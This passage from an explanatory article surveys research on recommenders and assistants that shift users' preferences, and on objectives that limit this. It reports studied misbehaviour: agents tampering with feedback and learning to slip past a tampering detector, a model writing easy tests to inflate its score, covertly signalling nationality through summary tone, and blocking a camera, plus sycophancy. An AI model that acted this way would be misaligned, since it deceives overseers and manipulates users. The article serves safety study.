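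No version stopped the change completely. The simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people encounter influences that push in many directions. The experiment on X's feed gives some reason for doubt, because the algorithm changed users' opinions even though there is no evidence that X had optimized for that.

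The result also depends on what the designer labels as delicate. In this experiment, readers' loyalty (how often they came back) was labelled robust, on the view that a recommender may build loyalty by giving good service. The recommenders therefore kept any incentive they had to make people return. On a platform such as Kuaishou, which trains for return visits, the same label would leave the most important kind of influence unaddressed.

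### Penalizing the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to learn from ordinary logs how a recommender would change its users. The logs contain the items that a recommender offered at each step and the one that the user chose. The method has three steps:

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over that person's current preferences.
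2. A fixed formula converts those preferences into a predicted choice from the next set of items. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose.
3. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the software lets it offer items to the model, samples a choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats.

The preferences u and each item x are lists of numbers, and their dot product x · u measures how much the person would value the item. The formula in step 2 makes the chance of choosing x proportional to its share of the items on offer times exp(βx · u). A higher β makes choices less random.

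A forecast doesn't show whether a change is bad. The researchers therefore define a few *safe shifts* that they trust, and penalize departures from them. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences, u₀. The other is the change that would happen under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call the natural shift. If nₜ stands for the preferences that a user would have at step t after random recommendations, the penalized system maximizes the total over time of

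x · uₜ + x · u₀ + x · nₜ

Under this objective, an item scores well only if it would also have appealed to the user as they were at the start and as they would have become under random recommendations. Unlike a path-specific objective, it still counts engagement from changed preferences, so influencing the user can raise the score if the gain exceeds the penalty.

The simulated users became more predictable when their preferences moved to certain values, so a long-horizon recommender had an incentive to move them there. The table shows the average total value over a run, measured under each of the three sets of preferences.

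| Recommender | Actual preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but users with their original preferences would have found the items worthless. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, to below that of the plain myopic recommender. The researchers describe this reduction as slight. The high sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized systems were trained to maximize it.

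These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which a platform concerned about safety would not want to rely on. When a long-horizon recommender trained only on the model learned from logs, the penalty still raised its true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But the unpenalized system's estimated sum under the learned model was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly but greatly understated how harmful the manipulative one was.

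Real logs would be harder to learn from, because people's preferences change for reasons that click records don't contain and the designer has to assume a formula for how people choose. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A random feed is also a strange stand-in for having no feed, because nobody's interests develop naturally by watching random videos. The penalty also applies to every change outside the safe list, including changes users would welcome.

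### Asking about a different action

Designers may not need to forecast how a user will develop if they can make the feedback itself harder to corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. The assistant might learn to make the user easier to satisfy, or more inclined to give high ratings.

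*Decoupled approval* changes two things. First, the feedback is approval, meaning that a supervisor judges an action with its long-term consequences in mind, so training can be myopic. Second, at each step the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the one it asked about.

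Suppose an assistant can either help or flatter a user. The user's honest rating is 5 for help and 2 for flattery, but a user who has just been flattered adds 4 points to any rating.

| | Help | Flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rating | 5 | 2 |
| User rates the action just taken | 5 | 6 |
| User rates an independently drawn action, and the assistant flatters half the time | 7 | 4 |

In the last row, flattery raises both ratings by an average of 2 points, so the objective no longer favours it. Uesato and colleagues prove that the method works this way whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

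They also think that assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise the ratings of those same actions in particular. Bob is such a case. After seeing a conspiracy theory, he rates showing one at 100 and doing nothing at −100; otherwise he rates them at −100 and 10. If the feed shows conspiracy theories with probability p and Bob gives his ratings afterwards, the average ratings are

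show: −100(1 − p) + 100p
do nothing: 10(1 − p) − 100p

Showing conspiracy theories gets the higher rating once p exceeds about 35%, so a feed that seldom shows them would learn to stop, while one that often does would learn to show more. This is still better than asking Bob about whatever the feed has just done, which favours conspiracy theories at any p.

The experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, so the agent can falsify its feedback by moving a block.

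| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
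| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic approval. Agents trained with it moved blocks they happened to pass but didn't go looking for them, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The detector's failure was similar to that of the filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments. In 98% of episodes, it caught an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

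Uesato and colleagues used a neural network trained on the true scores as the supervisor, so the agent couldn't persuade it, and the experiments did not test influence on people. In a chat product, the user would have to read one answer and then judge another that the assistant had proposed but not acted on. That is harder than rating what happened, because the user has to imagine how the other answer would have turned out.

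### Judging an action before its consequences

Three years after the path-specific objective, Sebastian Farquhar made a related proposal with a different group of colleagues at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, keep the long view but take it from an overseer. Where ordinary training adds all expected later rewards to the present one, MONA picks the action a in situation s that maximizes

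r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a)

The second term is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. An overseer might approve of a reply that teaches someone to solve equations because they expect it to be useful next month. The system's reward does not increase if that person comes back every day, so training does not teach it to encourage the habit.

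Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, so its measured score was high but its programs were poor. Training with MONA led to a lower measured score but better programs. The third setting was a simple grid world, where an agent with a long horizon blocked a camera so that it could score twice, and a MONA agent did not.

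The second setting comes closest to influence on a person. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't learn this, because the summary was not rewarded for making the later decision easier.

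The hints returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes by having a frozen model make the decision from each summary and using the result as the approval score. The summariser learned to steer that model through the tone of its text, even though training was still myopic. In a product, a reward model trained to predict which replies lead to return visits could cause the same problem. The reward model would score one reply at a time, as YouTube's old recommender chose one video at a time, but each score would include the reply's predicted effect on later visits.

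MONA does not prevent influence that works within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that it can't fix sycophancy, and that the system still has an incentive to make the approver think well of its actions. If the approver is the user, a persuasive reply is still rewarded immediately. Using a separate overseer removes that reward, but the system may then learn to impress the overseer.

Fixing both problems together is difficult. RLHS, a method that Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces sycophancy by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge an answer. That makes flattery less effective, but it also rewards the system for consequences, which MONA is designed to prevent. MONA also keeps a system from learning a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. The MONA paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked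 like a blunder to top players at the time.

### A budget for influence

Some influence is unavoidable, so *bounded influence* limits it without forbidding it. *Constructive Alignment* compares a person's preferences θₜ under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

E is the expected value and d is a measure of distance. The system may use only policies that meet two conditions:

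Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B
Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is the total budget and δ is a cap at each step. Suppose someone's interest in politics would have stayed at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a feed raises it to 0.55 and keeps it there. The feed uses 0.05 of its budget each week, so a budget of 1 lasts 20 weeks. A brief enthusiasm of the same size would use far less of the budget, so the budget mainly restricts lasting changes.

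The paper presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the whole distance from the baseline at step t, so δ limits how far a person can move and allows a sudden jump within that distance. Comparing expected values also lets opposite effects cancel. If a feed were equally likely to push a reader left or right, the average would stay the same and Δ(t) would be zero. Both flaws look fixable, for instance by comparing whole distributions and limiting the change from one step to the next. The paper leaves open the harder choices of distance measure, baseline and the size of δ. It reports no experiments.

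### Eight objectives, each with a flaw

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system whose users can change. Three of them, the real-time, final and initial rewards, came up earlier in the discussion of Bob. The others include simplified forms of several proposals in this section.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Influence pays if it raises later ratings |
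| Final reward | The user at the end | Ignores objections that the user had before changing |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have been at each step without the system | Gives no credit for improving on the natural course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the system must leave the natural course unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
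| Myopic reward | The user now, for one step | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One state of the user that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state that the user could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place the path-specific objective and the preference-shift penalty under natural shifts, meaning the changes in preference that would happen without the system. They illustrate a remaining failure with a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Without the system he would keep his ambition and never act on it, so an assistant that serves his natural preferences still pushes him into poetry. Bounded influence resembles a looser form of the constrained objective and comes close to it when the influence budget is zero.

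ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow only influence that is clearly good. It first requires a policy π to be *unambiguously desirable*:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as the person would judge it in state θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must consider the system at least as good as no system. Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another.

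Only inaction passes in Bob's case, because his natural self objects to any conspiracy theory, and that seems right. But the same rule stops the personal trainer from nudging Diana off her sofa, because she doesn't want the nudge while she is tired. *Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend doing nothing in real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive, and suggest that if no useful action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

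### Why the choice is partly moral

No formula that uses only rewards and transitions can make a system nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, because their cases are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues point out that if it is right to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, a system that might meet either person would get at least one case wrong. Not everyone agrees that the system should nudge Diana, since doing so against her present wishes may be paternalistic.

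More information can separate some cases. *Constructive Alignment* also proposes that a system should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. Conspiracy theories would usually fail that test, and a suggestion to go for a run would pass. The test can't settle disagreements about values, so the paper limits it to factual errors. The paper also proposes that people should endorse what happened to them when they look back. On its own, this condition has the same weakness as the final reward, because Bob would endorse his conversion after being influenced.

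Teaching shows why a designer can't avoid the moral question by forbidding influence. If the designer of a tutoring system with a path-specific objective labels a pupil's interest in mathematics as delicate, training gives the system no credit for making the pupil keener, although many parents would want that. If the designer labels it as robust, training rewards any effective way of making the pupil keener, including prizes that make the subject feel dull without them. Bounded influence with a human tutor as the baseline would allow ordinary enthusiasm, but an unusually inspiring system would reach the limit.

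Users' own wishes about how to change could help. Someone who signs up for a language course has chosen to become a person who speaks the language and perhaps enjoys studying it. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such wishes directly, because it assigns rewards to actions and not to changes in preferences. They suggest adding these wishes to the model, but a designer would still have to decide how long an earlier wish should bind someone who has since changed their mind.

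### Use in products

None of the papers behind these methods reports using one in a product, and Farquhar and colleagues advise against training today's systems with MONA. They consider the risks from current systems too limited to justify the lost performance, and recommend better monitoring first. Some products already have part of what these methods require, since RLHF on single answers with paid annotators is myopic and the approval comes from people other than the users. But developers adopted short horizons largely because long ones are hard to train, and a new version of the product may drop them for practical reasons too.

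A company that adopted one of these objectives would also have to change how it chooses releases. The penalized recommender lost about 30% of its engagement in simulation. If the company ran an ordinary A/B test scored on engagement, it would ship the version that changed its users instead. The path-specific experiment avoided this problem because the researchers applied the new objective to the selection step. To do the same, a company would need an estimate of how its users would have behaved if the product had not changed them.
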